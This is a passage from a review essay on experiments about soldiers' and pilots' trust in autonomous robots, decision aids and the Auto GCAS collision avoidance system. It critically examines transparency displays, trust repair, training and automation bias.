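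Boyce and colleagues predicted that more transparency would raise trust, although a year earlier Chen had co-written the warning against expecting this. On one questionnaire, average trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the middle group and fell slightly in the other two. This pattern was statistically significant, but no two groups differed significantly. A second questionnaire showed no significant effect. On four questions that all the groups could answer, the average scores were 78.2, 78.4 and 76.0 percent, so the extra information made little practical difference to what people knew. The researchers still concluded that such displays had the potential to "improve Soldier trust". Their participants were students, and the task involved no decision that the robot could have helped them make.

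Two later experiments gave clearer results. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, found that people trusted the robot most and kept track of the situation best when the display showed predicted outcomes as well as actions and reasons. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 people monitor the robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. Displays with more levels of information again produced more trust and better awareness. Neither experiment found the extra workload that Chen's group had expected.

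According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), earlier research on people working with such machines mostly used ones that never made mistakes. When a machine is faultless, trusting it more means trusting it more accurately, so those experiments cannot show whether transparency helps people recognise a faulty one.

In the project's last experiment, reported in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), participants watched a simulated squad and its robot move through a training course while also searching the scene for targets. The simulated soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted events and did the wrong thing.

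After seeing an error, participants rated the robot as less reliable, and their ratings recovered slowly even when it made no more mistakes. They also became less confident in their own judgement of its reliability, and remained so for the rest of the trials. They trusted the robot less and found it less likeable, intelligent and safe. A fuller explanation raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information.

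The robot always reported its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome, and in some trials it also gave the underlying logic. Because the experiment compared explanations with fuller explanations, it does not show that explanations are useless after a mistake. The fall in trust is also not evidence of undertrust, because participants had learned something true about the robot.

Neither the robot's errors nor its explanations affected how many targets participants found, how hard they felt they were working or how well they followed the situation. Since the participants searched for the targets themselves, this suggests the explanations did not distract them. We can't tell from this whether people who trusted the robot more made better decisions.

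### When explanations improve decisions

In *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), 61 students at a US military college, with an average age of 19, each completed eight simulated missions. In each mission, the student searched 15 buildings after a robot scout had declared each one safe or dangerous, and decided whether to put on protective gear before entering. Entering a dangerous building without the gear led to injury and a three-minute penalty, but the gear took 20 seconds to put on and another 20 to take off. The robot was right about 12 of the 15 buildings. In half of the missions, it also stated its confidence in each assessment, for example 78 percent.

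| Average result | No confidence figure | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Students' sense that they understood the robot (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correct answers about which part was faulty | 41.4% | 27.5% |

When the robot stated its confidence as a figure, students trusted it much more but followed it less often, and they made better decisions. The robot had a faulty sensor, and its stated confidence fell when that sensor conflicted with the others, so low figures marked the recommendations most likely to be wrong. The figures probably caused both the higher trust and the better decisions, rather than trust improving the decisions, because students could use them to judge when to depend on the robot.

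Without the figures, students followed almost nine in ten of a robot's recommendations, even though they rated it below the middle of the trust scale. They had little other information to guide them. Anyone who recorded only their behaviour would have concluded that they trusted the robot.

People can misjudge how well they understand a machine (see the last two rows of the table). When the robot stated its confidence, students felt they understood it better but were worse at identifying the part that needed repair.

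### The ship-collision experiments

A similar display had no effect in a more recent experiment. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked 56 American psychology undergraduates to steer a simulated ship away from another vessel. The students took part online for course credit. A decision aid recommended a direction and was right on 24 of the 32 problems that required a turn. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence level for each recommendation.

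| Group | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw confidence figures | 76.2% | 60.6% | 15.6 points |
| Did not see them | 74.5% | 51.3% | 23.2 points |

The figures were meant to help students tell good advice from bad. The students who saw them were, if anything, slightly worse at it, although chance could easily explain the differences between the groups. Trust was also similar, at 7.2 out of 10 with the figures and 8.1 without, and the ships passed at about the same distance.

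The confidence figures may have failed here because they never fell low enough to change a decision. The stated confidence varied only between 65 and 80 percent, while the aid's real accuracy ranged from about 59 percent on the hardest problems to 100 percent on the easiest. A student who saw "65 percent" had little reason to overrule the aid, since its advice was still more likely to be right than wrong.

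In the other experiment, Pharmer and colleagues gave 72 undergraduates an aid that took account of navigation rules, which usually favour a right turn, and explained this in the instructions. They compared the results with those of an earlier study, whose aid had ignored the rules. Students followed correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule, 61 percent of the time, up from 48 percent in the earlier study. They followed wrong advice 68 percent of the time, down from 85. This looks like better calibration, but the two studies used different people, and the researchers had changed the aid as well as the instructions, so the change cannot be attributed to the explanation alone. The paper also contradicts itself, reporting in one place that the ships passed at safer distances than before and in another that they did not.

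One weak result does not settle whether transparency helps. A 2023 meta-analysis, which pooled many studies, found that transparency generally made people working with automation more accurate and more reliant on it. Pharmer and colleagues had expected the same but concluded that the benefit depends on the kind of transparency.

Their results also show that trust and reliance are only loosely connected. In the experiment with 72 students, the correlation between the two was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often students followed the aid. A 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens found an even weaker link between trust and dependence, one that was not statistically significant. Changing the automation's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as it affected dependence. Researchers who measure only trust can therefore overestimate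 how far they have changed behaviour.

### How much the machine's performance counts

In a 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots, the psychologist Peter Hancock and colleagues divided the influences on trust into those from the robot, the person and the environment. The robot's performance, including its reliability and predictability, had the strongest link with trust, as Boyce and colleagues noted when they designed their display. People's characteristics had only a weak link, but Hancock's team warned that few studies had examined them.

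Later work suggests that trust depends more on the person than earlier research had indicated. A 2016 meta-analysis of automated systems other than robots found a moderate link between trust and people's characteristics. Hancock and a different group of colleagues updated the robot analysis in 2021 and found measurable effects from all three sources.

These analyses support the engineers' view that the surest way to make people trust a machine is to make it work well. They are less useful for ranking the influences on trust, because the size of an effect depends partly on how much the experimenters changed the feature. For example, a robot that fails constantly will lose more trust than one that is slightly unfriendly.

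### Appearance, manners and the use of force

Recent experiments give only limited support to the Air Force chief scientist's view that people trust machines with humanlike features more. Wang and colleagues gave their scout robot the shape of a dog in half the missions, expecting students to trust it as they might a real dog. The effect of shape on trust was marginally significant.

Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, had 50 young men talk and make decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some of the men and stayed still with others. It sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. These errors reduced its influence and the men's trust in it, whether or not it was expressive.

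Expressiveness did change how the men reacted. When the animated robot made errors, the men's levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding, rose. The men with the highest levels trusted the robot least and took its advice least often. Ayaz and colleagues suggest that people see a motionless robot's mistake as a malfunction and an animated robot's mistake as bad behaviour. In this experiment, lifelike manners did not preserve trust in a robot that gave bad advice. Some of the advice was illogical, so the men who rejected it were deciding well. A separate objection is that friendly manners might mislead soldiers about a machine.

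The Air Force studies of guard robots tested what people think when a machine uses force. In the first study's video, a robot used a Taser on a visitor, and it was unclear whether the robot or the visitor was at fault. The researchers found that women and men differed in how much they trusted the robot, but they did not vary anything about the robot itself, so the result gives designers little guidance.

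In a later version, the Air Force psychologist Joseph Lyons and colleagues varied whether the robot's decisions were reliable and what volunteers learned about its intentions. Volunteers trusted the reliable robot more, and the stated intentions also affected how trustworthy they considered it. They were more willing to see such robots in military settings than in public places. The studies recorded the opinions of onlookers, who had no decision to make and did not have to work beside the robot or risk being its target.

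### Repairing trust after a mistake

A robot can also respond to its own errors. *Do You Still Trust Me?* (Esterwood and Robert, 2021) lists four ways to do this, drawn from research on how people regain one another's trust. An apology expresses regret, a denial rejects the blame and usually points to an outside cause, an explanation gives the reason for what happened, and a promise commits the speaker to doing better.

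Wang and colleagues tested one of these methods in the building searches. In half of the missions, the robot acknowledged each mistake and said that it would update its algorithms after returning to base. This had no significant effect on trust, on how often students followed the robot or on how many correct decisions they made. That may be because the researchers told the students before each mission that they were working with a new robot, so they would never see the improvement.

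Other findings are inconsistent. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) cites a review in which apologies worked better soon after the machine's mistake and explanations worked less well when the mistake was serious. Promises had no consistent effect of their own, and no method proved better than the rest.

Restoring trust would not always be desirable, even with a method that worked every time. If a robot's camera fails in fog and the robot apologises persuasively, the soldier may drop a justified doubt and overtrust the robot the next time there is fog. Restoring trust makes sense if someone has fixed the fault, or if the soldier's trust has fallen further than the fault warrants.

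Webb and Hunt, engineers at the University of Bristol, argue that teams should aim for sufficient trust rather than simply restore lost trust. They call this "trust satisficing". Before a mission, team members would answer questions about their trust in the robots and learn how the robots make decisions and where they might fail. During the mission, software would estimate trust from signs such as how often people override a robot, how near they stay to it and perhaps their heart rate. It would compare that estimate with the trust the task requires.

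If people trusted a machine less than the task required, the team could try to raise their trust, or give a person more control so that the task required less of it. For example, a person would take closer control of an unreliable drone flying near civilians. If people trusted a robot too much, the team could lower their trust by warning them that it was near the limits of its ability. Transferring control is the most promising part of the proposal because it lets a person's doubts restrict what the machine does.

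The proposal has little experimental support so far. In one study, 22 participants each worked with two robots in a search, and the researchers interrupted communications partway through. Changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant said of the silent robot, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." A correlation in such a small group does not show that software could reliably infer trust from movement during a mission.

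The idea of sufficiency also has a weakness, because a task can require more trust than the robot deserves. A unit short of people, for example, may need to trust a robot more than its record justifies. Webb and Hunt's framework allows the unit to hand over control instead, but raising trust might seem easier.

An experiment on software that adapts to its user shows why teams would need to check results as well as trust. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two experiments with a total of 54 University of Michigan students. The US Air Force's research office helped fund the work. Students searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, the software advised them whether to send an armoured robot in first, which protected their health but took about 15 seconds. One version of the software learned how much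 each student valued health relative to time and adjusted its advice to match.

In the second experiment, with 24 students, the software started with no information about what people valued. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 when the software adapted its advice to the student and 0.42 when it did not learn. With adaptive advice, students followed an average of 35.6 out of 40 recommendations instead of 28.2, and they felt they had performed better. Their actual score, which combined remaining health and time according to each student's own priorities, was also higher, at 51.6 compared with 45.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. An experiment with only 24 people could miss a modest improvement, so the adaptive software may have helped a little.

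In the first experiment, with 30 students, the software started with a good estimate of what similar people wanted, and adapting it further did not raise trust. Average performance was lower with the adaptive version (55.8 against 61.5), but again not significantly. Together, the experiments give stronger evidence that people trust and follow a machine that shares their priorities than that they perform better with it.

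### Fighter pilots and one unreliable drone

Few of these experiments used experienced military personnel. An exception is a simulator study by Lyons and colleagues, which Dolan (2024) describes in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. The participants were 13 serving and retired fighter pilots who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35.

The researchers wanted to know whether one unreliable machine makes people distrust the others around it, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. They thought this mattered to the Air Force because it plans to have pilots work with groups of drones. Earlier studies had tested the effect only in laboratory settings. In this study, each pilot sat in a realistic cockpit simulator, watched four drones at a time, reported any unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. One drone made errors in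 four of the six scenarios, and all the drones were reliable in the other two.

The pilots' distrust of the faulty drone did not spread significantly to the reliable ones. Dealing with the faulty drone took more mental effort, and pilots reported less workload with drones they trusted more. Lyons and colleagues also gave some drones different names and stated capabilities to see whether this would help pilots tell them apart, but it made no detectable difference.

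The pilots showed the kind of resolution that Lee and See describe, since they distinguished a machine that deserved distrust from others that did not. Expertise may have helped them, but the study had no novices for comparison, so it cannot confirm that. With 13 pilots, it could also have missed a small pull-down effect, and Lyons said that other researchers need to repeat the study. The pilots were also told to look for errors. A pilot in combat, who has an enemy to watch as well, might not notice which drone had gone wrong. The main findings are about trust and workload, so they don't show that pilots who judged the drones well also chose the right one for the strike.

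## Experiments that change the person through instruction, practice and team training

Teaching people about a machine, or having them practice with it, does not change how reliable the machine is. If a course improves results, the improvement must come from the people, so these experiments are the most direct test of whether psychologists can change how soldiers use autonomous systems. Greater trust is an improvement only if people trusted the machine too little before.

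### Explaining why a machine makes mistakes

People who have seen a machine fail may stop relying on it even if it is usually right. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested whether an explanation could prevent this. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and judged whether each showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes.

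At first, the students assumed that the aid was reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even the reliable versions, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

Suppose someone is told that an aid sometimes mistakes a bush for a soldier because it searches for human outlines. That person may find the mistakes understandable and forgive them. But the explanation is equally true of an aid that errs on one slide in 50 and one that errs on every third slide, so it doesn't help the person decide how much to trust either. An instructor who explains only why a machine errs may remove justified doubts along with unjustified ones.

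Teaching soldiers the machine's error rate as well would help, but only up to a point. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022), a survey of research on calibration, points out that a user who knows a machine was 99 percent accurate in testing still doesn't know whether the present case is the one in 100 that it gets wrong. The present case may also be unlike anything in the tests. Instructors can teach soldiers which conditions cause errors, but soldiers still have to recognise those conditions when they meet them.

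### Telling operators which way a machine errs

Navies use software to search sonar images of the seabed for mines. Its designers usually set it to raise many false alarms, because a missed mine can sink a ship. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied whether operators benefit from knowing about this setting. They recruited 70 people, with an average age of 20, at Dalhousie University in Canada. The participants looked for mines with and without an aid that drew a rectangle around suspicious objects. The aid had two settings, which made different errors but the same number of them:

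| Setting | Mines found in 50 images with a mine | False alarms in 50 images without one | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 39 | 6 | 83 |
| More false alarms | 45 | 12 | 83 |

All participants worked with both settings, but the researchers told only half of them which one was in use and how often to expect false alarms. Their script gave the rates, 12 and 24 percent, as shares of all images, but they were shares of the images without a mine. A participant who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were.

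The informed participants trusted the aid more at every setting. The information also affected their reliance. When the aid raised more alarms, uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine themselves, although mines were no more common. Informed participants' willingness barely changed. Knocton and colleagues interpret the uninformed group's shift as automation bias.

Neither effect helped participants find mines. Knowing the false-alarm rate did not significantly improve how well they distinguished images with mines from those without. Participants were right 84 percent of the time in their second session without the aid, and 81 and 82 percent of the time with it. When the aid was set to produce more false alarms, they were significantly worse at telling the images apart than in that unaided session. The instruction therefore raised trust in an aid that did not help practised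 participants. Trained sonar operators might do better, since they would recognise more of the aid's mistakes.

Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell people how likely an alarm is to be genuine. This depends on how common mines are as well as on the aid. If *p* is the share of images that contain a mine, *h* the share of those mines the aid finds, and *f* the share of empty images on which it raises a false alarm, then:

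chance that an alarm is genuine = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Half of the images in the experiment contained a mine, so with the second setting 45 of every 57 alarms were genuine, or 79 percent. Mines are much rarer in practice. If 100 images in 10,000 contained one, the same aid would raise 90 genuine alarms and 2,376 false ones, so fewer than 4 percent would be genuine. It would raise no alarm on the other 7,534 images, only ten of which would contain a mine.

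An operator in those waters should doubt each alarm but still check it, because a mine can do great damage, and should be quite confident that no mine is present when the aid gives no alarm. Someone who learned to use the aid on a set of images in which half showed mines would trust its alarms far too readily at sea.

### Practice, mistakes and fatigue

Practice can leave people trusting a machine too much or too little. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote in their study of West Point cadets, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Yet the students in Dzindolet's studies lost trust in reliable aids after seeing them err. A course in which the machine never fails may therefore make soldiers inattentive, and one in which it fails for no visible reason may make them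 distrust a useful machine. A more sensible course would have the machine fail under the same conditions as in service, so that soldiers could learn when to expect failures. None of the experiments described here compared such a course with ordinary instruction.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) used two measures that would work well for scoring such a comparison. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, they had serving military personnel search sonar images with an aid that circled possible threats. They defined misuse as the share of the aid's wrong cues that a person accepted, and disuse as the share of its correct cues that a person rejected. A course that only made people more accepting would reduce disuse but increase misuse, whereas better calibration would reduce at least one without increasing the other.

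The study was about fatigue. The participants were 41 active-duty personnel, 29 years old on average, who had formal training in this kind of search. They completed four sessions of up to three hours each while staying awake for more than 24 hours, and the researchers analysed results from the 36 who were confirmed to have stayed awake. Each person worked without the aid once, in the morning or early evening, and with it in the other three sessions. The aid's error rates are secret because its mistakes resembled those of equipment in service, but the rates stayed the same throughout.

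With the aid, people's accuracy held steady as the night went on, but their trust in it fell. Their confidence in their decisions also became a less reliable sign of whether they were right. This matters because commanders use such confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a suspected mine.

As the participants grew more tired, they also gained experience with the aid and had dismissed many false alarms by morning, so the study cannot show whether tiredness or experience lowered their trust. It also does not show that the aid protected accuracy, because nobody worked without it late at night. It does show that trust can change over a single day while the machine and the results stay the same. Trainers who measure trust in rested people at the end of a course may learn little about how much those people will trust the machine after a night on watch.

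### Marines who train their own robot

Team training often has people practise together until each can predict what the others will do. Daniel Yurkovich, a US Marine Corps major, proposed similar training for infantry and robots. He argued that Marines will mistrust machines they cannot understand or train with every day, and that real ground robots are too expensive and complicated for daily practice.

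Government Executive's *Soldiers Don't Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* describes his solution. A Marine would receive a robot, a game console and a removable device containing the robot's AI. The AI would start with roughly what a new Marine learns at infantry school. The Marine would teach it inside a game, then fit the device to the robot for exercises or operations. Engineers call this approach interactive machine learning because a system's user, as well as its programmer, shapes what it learns.

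Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues (2020) tested part of the idea in *This is my robot. There are many like it, but this one is mine*, with 40 infantry Marines, from lance corporals to sergeants, at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina. One group used a game to train a robot's behaviour, while the other used a game to learn what a ready-made robot could do. Each Marine then had a real robot inspect a box in a courtyard and search a building, and decided when to send a small team of Marines in after it.

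While the robot worked, the Marine had to count blocks on a screen, a task that stood in for a squad leader's other duties. The researchers tracked how often and how long each Marine looked at the robot's camera feed and treated these looks as an indicator of trust.

A researcher secretly steered the supposedly autonomous robot, imitating each Marine's style of play for the first group and following a fixed script for the second. If a Marine asked to steer the robot, the researchers claimed to be having trouble with the remote control.

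The Marines who trained their robot spent significantly longer in the game, but Yurkovich and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in signs of trust or in performance on the counting task. They found weak evidence that Marines who spent more time preferred a robot they had trained. Bad weather ended the experiment early, and the sample was smaller than planned, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

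A larger sample could have helped compare the two kinds of preparation, but it could not have shown whether either is better than none, because both groups practised. No AI learned from the Marines, so the experiment tested whether people trust a robot they believe they have trained. Looking at the camera less often could reflect well-founded trust or a failure to monitor the robot, and telling these apart would require a robot that sometimes made mistakes the Marine could catch.

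Yurkovich and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gutzwiller and Reeder, in which people trusted software more if they had helped to choose how it developed. Gutzwiller and Reeder suggested that the "IKEA effect", people's tendency to value things more if they helped make them, might contribute to this. If so, a Marine who helped train a robot could overtrust it out of pride, even if it was badly trained. But hours of training might also teach the Marine what the robot tends to do at a doorway or a blind corner, which would be a sound basis for trust. Researchers could test whether trust came from pride or knowledge by secretly giving some Marines a robot that had learned badly and seeing who noticed.

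### Whether a little knowledge of AI is dangerous

A short introduction to AI might also turn mistrust into over-reliance. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who know nothing about AI would tend to reject its advice, those who know a little would rely on it too much, and those who know a lot would judge it about right. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

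A survey covered about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents did the same aircraft-identification task that West Point cadets did later, with advice from an AI or a human analyst in most rounds. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft.

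The researchers scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined familiarity (such as having read about AI in the news), experience (programming, or using applications and recognising them as AI) and knowledge, measured by two quiz questions so hard that only 25 people answered both correctly. A statistical model then estimated how often people would change their answer after advice from an AI:

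| Measure of background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn predicted the rise and fall, but there are several reasons to doubt that it shows people moving from aversion to automation bias and then to good judgement.

Changing an answer is an error only if the new answer is wrong. The researchers randomised whether the AI's advice was correct, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect versions, so it was right only about half the time. People who ignored it were therefore not undertrusting it, although they could not have known how accurate it was and the researchers described some versions as extensively tested. The least informed respondents also changed their answers about as often as the best informed, so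 it is odd to call one group averse and the other well calibrated on this evidence.

The 16 percent figure for the combined score is doubtful too. It matches what the model's equation gives for a perfect score of 1, but the highest actual score was 0.86, for which the equation gives about 19 percent. Three-quarters of respondents scored below roughly 0.31, so the curve at high scores is based on relatively few people. The raw averages also fell after peaking near the middle of the range, so the equation probably isn't the only reason for the decline.

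Whether people changed their answers in the right direction is better evidence. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased. They may have taken the AI's disagreement as a reason to recheck their answers, which is a sensible response to any adviser.

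The main limitation is that Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not teach them anything. Respondents who knew more about AI probably differed from the rest in other ways, and the model could adjust for only some of these, such as age and education. The curve compares different people surveyed at one time, so it does not show how a two-day course would change a soldier. It is still a good reason to test people's decisions after an introductory course, in case they have become more willing to accept bad advice.

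The West Point study also leaves the effect of teaching unclear. The academy teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the background score, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. The cadets also followed wrong advice less often. But when Kahn and colleagues analysed the two groups together, a person's background in AI did not significantly predict how often they followed wrong advice, while being a cadet did. Something else about the cadets, such as their military training or how the academy selects students, may explain their advantage.

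The cadets and civilians had almost the same overall trust scores but different opinions of AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians clearly tended to agree. Cadets were also more likely to see AI as dangerous, and more likely to see many beneficial uses for it. If their education caused these differences, it made them more discriminating about AI but not more trusting overall.

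Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training against automation bias could work, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services. A more direct test would be to randomly assign soldiers to take a course on AI either before or after the task.

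Trainers would also have to decide what to teach. In the nine-country experiment, hearing that the AI had undergone extensive testing made people with above-average trust in AI considerably more likely to take its advice. This information made less difference to people with below-average trust, so test results may be less persuasive to mistrustful soldiers, the group the armed forces most want to reach.

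People's opinions of their own ability matter as well. Respondents who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, while those who got every one wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time. That difference was reasonable, because the practice rounds had shown them how good they were. Without such feedback, people may overrate themselves. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people underused an AI's predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they underestimated the AI. If soldiers are similar, a course to raise their trust in a machine would address the smaller cause. It might help more to show them their own scores beside the machine's, under the conditions in which they will have to choose between the two.

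## Pilots and the automatic ground collision avoidance system

Since 2014, US Air Force fighter pilots have flown with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a jet when it calculates that a crash into the ground is imminent, steers the jet away, and then returns control to the pilot. Researchers studied the test pilots who helped develop the system and later the operational pilots who received it, making Auto GCAS the best-documented case of military trust in a system that overrides a person.

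Auto GCAS prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, says on its page *Auto GCAS* that such crashes account for 26 percent of Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Some pilots fixate on a target. Others become disoriented, for example in cloud, and feel level while the aircraft dives upside down. Hard manoeuvres can also drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, with another 15 to recover, and a pilot in that state can't respond to a warning.

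### When the system takes control

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how the system works. The computer locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain, projects its path, builds a profile of the ground nearby and compares the two. If the path is about to meet the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight. It returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

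The pilot can override the system, switch it off or add to its correction. In one rescue that Lockheed Martin describes, a student passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre, woke as the F-16 was levelling itself and pulled up harder.

The timing of the automatic recovery depends on the last moment at which pulling up would still clear the ground. In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers identify runs in which a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Pilots reached their limit about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. If the machine took over earlier than that, they would consider it a nuisance, because they would not yet see a need to pull up. The engineers therefore had to fit all their safety margins, for errors in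 the map, the sensors and the predicted recovery, into those 1.5 seconds.

Earlier attempts to define a nuisance had used height above the ground. A simplified calculation shows why time works better. Suppose an aircraft dives at constant speed *v* and angle *θ* towards flat ground, with its wings already level. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, a 5 g recovery with 1.5 seconds to spare has to start at this height:

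height = 1.5 × *v* × sin *θ* + (*v*² / *g*) × ln[(5 − cos *θ*) / 4]

The first term is the height lost in 1.5 seconds, and the second is the height lost during the pull-up. At 200 metres per second, the results are:

| Dive angle | Lost in 1.5 seconds | Lost in the pull-up | Height at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 150 m | 134 m | 284 m |
| 60° | 260 m | 480 m | 740 m |

A fixed limit of 740 metres would suit the steep dive, but in the shallow one the machine would take control about six seconds earlier than necessary. If the limit were 284 metres, which would suit the shallow dive, the aircraft would crash in the steep one.

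### Why engineers limited needless interventions

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list three design rules in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but ranking it last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and if it kept interrupting them, it would probably be off when they needed it. Testers kept the same priority when they adapted Auto GCAS for the newer F-35. The test director said in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights* that the first objective was "to do no harm".

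Older systems that only warned the pilot gave so many needless warnings that pilots turned them off, and a study for the Pentagon in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems. The engineers reasoned that better warnings could not solve the problem, because even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react and reliably begin a proper recovery. A warning 2 seconds before the last moment would break the 1.5-second limit, and a later one would leave too little time, so the aircraft had to carry out the recovery itself.

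That argument assumes that an early warning bothers pilots as much as an early loss of control, which may not be true. *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025), from the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, describes a system for the Navy's older F/A-18 Hornets that gives visual and audible warnings and takes over only if the pilot fails to respond. Even so, test crews made 16 flights over desert and mountains to check that it would not give false warnings or take over needlessly.

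The pull-up also had to be acceptable to pilots. A gentle recovery would have to start earlier, so the engineers chose an aggressive one and used pilots' comments to check it. Pilots learn to avoid hitting the ground in much the same way, by levelling the wings and pulling hard. When the system acts, it does roughly what a pilot who had noticed the danger would do, at about the same time.

Pilots' doubts were only one reason Auto GCAS took 30 years to reach service. Engineers began in 1984 with a version that used radar to sense the ground and worked only in limited conditions. By 1996 the Air Force had run out of money for the work, and Sweden joined the next rounds of testing. The programme revived after 2003, when the US defense secretary ordered the services to halve their accidents.

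Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, also learned that combat systems often received money ahead of safety systems. Some people in the Air Force believed that crashing into the ground "weeds out the weak", so good pilots would not need the collision avoidance system. Its supporters responded by promoting it as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety.

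### What the test pilots reported

From 2012 to 2014 the Air Force's basic research office funded a study of the people who had developed the system (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led the study. His team gave 15 experimental test pilots an online questionnaire and interviewed them for about 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots had worked with Auto GCAS for a median of 2.5 years, and all had flown with it at least once. The researchers also watched test missions and went to the pilots' conferences and social events.

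Lyons and colleagues found that the absence of false alarms was the biggest reason the pilots trusted the system. The pilots accepted it much more readily once they were satisfied that it would not interfere with them. They also trusted it because it had performed well in tests, the pull-up was familiar, and they could see it coming. Two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the recovery begins.

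Eleven pilots marked their first and latest levels of trust on a graph, against how capable they thought the system was. A diagonal line showed where trust would match capability. The pilots tended to start below the line and finish just under it, so by their own account they had moved from undertrust towards calibrated trust. Koltai and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may be explained by the "healthy skepticism" test pilots learn in training, which makes them withhold trust until they have seen enough of a system to justify it.

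The graph is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks. The pilots rated both their own trust and the system's capability, and they were recalling first impressions that were sometimes years old. Test pilots also regard scepticism as part of the job, so a mark just below the line may partly reflect how they think a good test pilot should feel.

Sixty-four percent of the pilots were comfortable with a level of automation at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto GCAS chose the lowest levels. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 of the system's engineers the same question, and 80 percent chose the same level as most pilots.

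Some test pilots foresaw that pilots might trust the system too much. Three of the 15 said that Auto GCAS would change the way pilots fly, and one reported feeling more comfortable at lower altitudes because of it. Pilots could also use the chevrons to judge how low they could fly. Pilots who test systems during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test systems for operational use typically wanted them on.

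Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment in which only some pilots would see the chevrons and researchers would compare how low each group flew. It would show whether information that helps people understand a machine can also lead them to take more risks with it. Most laboratory work on transparency has not tested this possibility.

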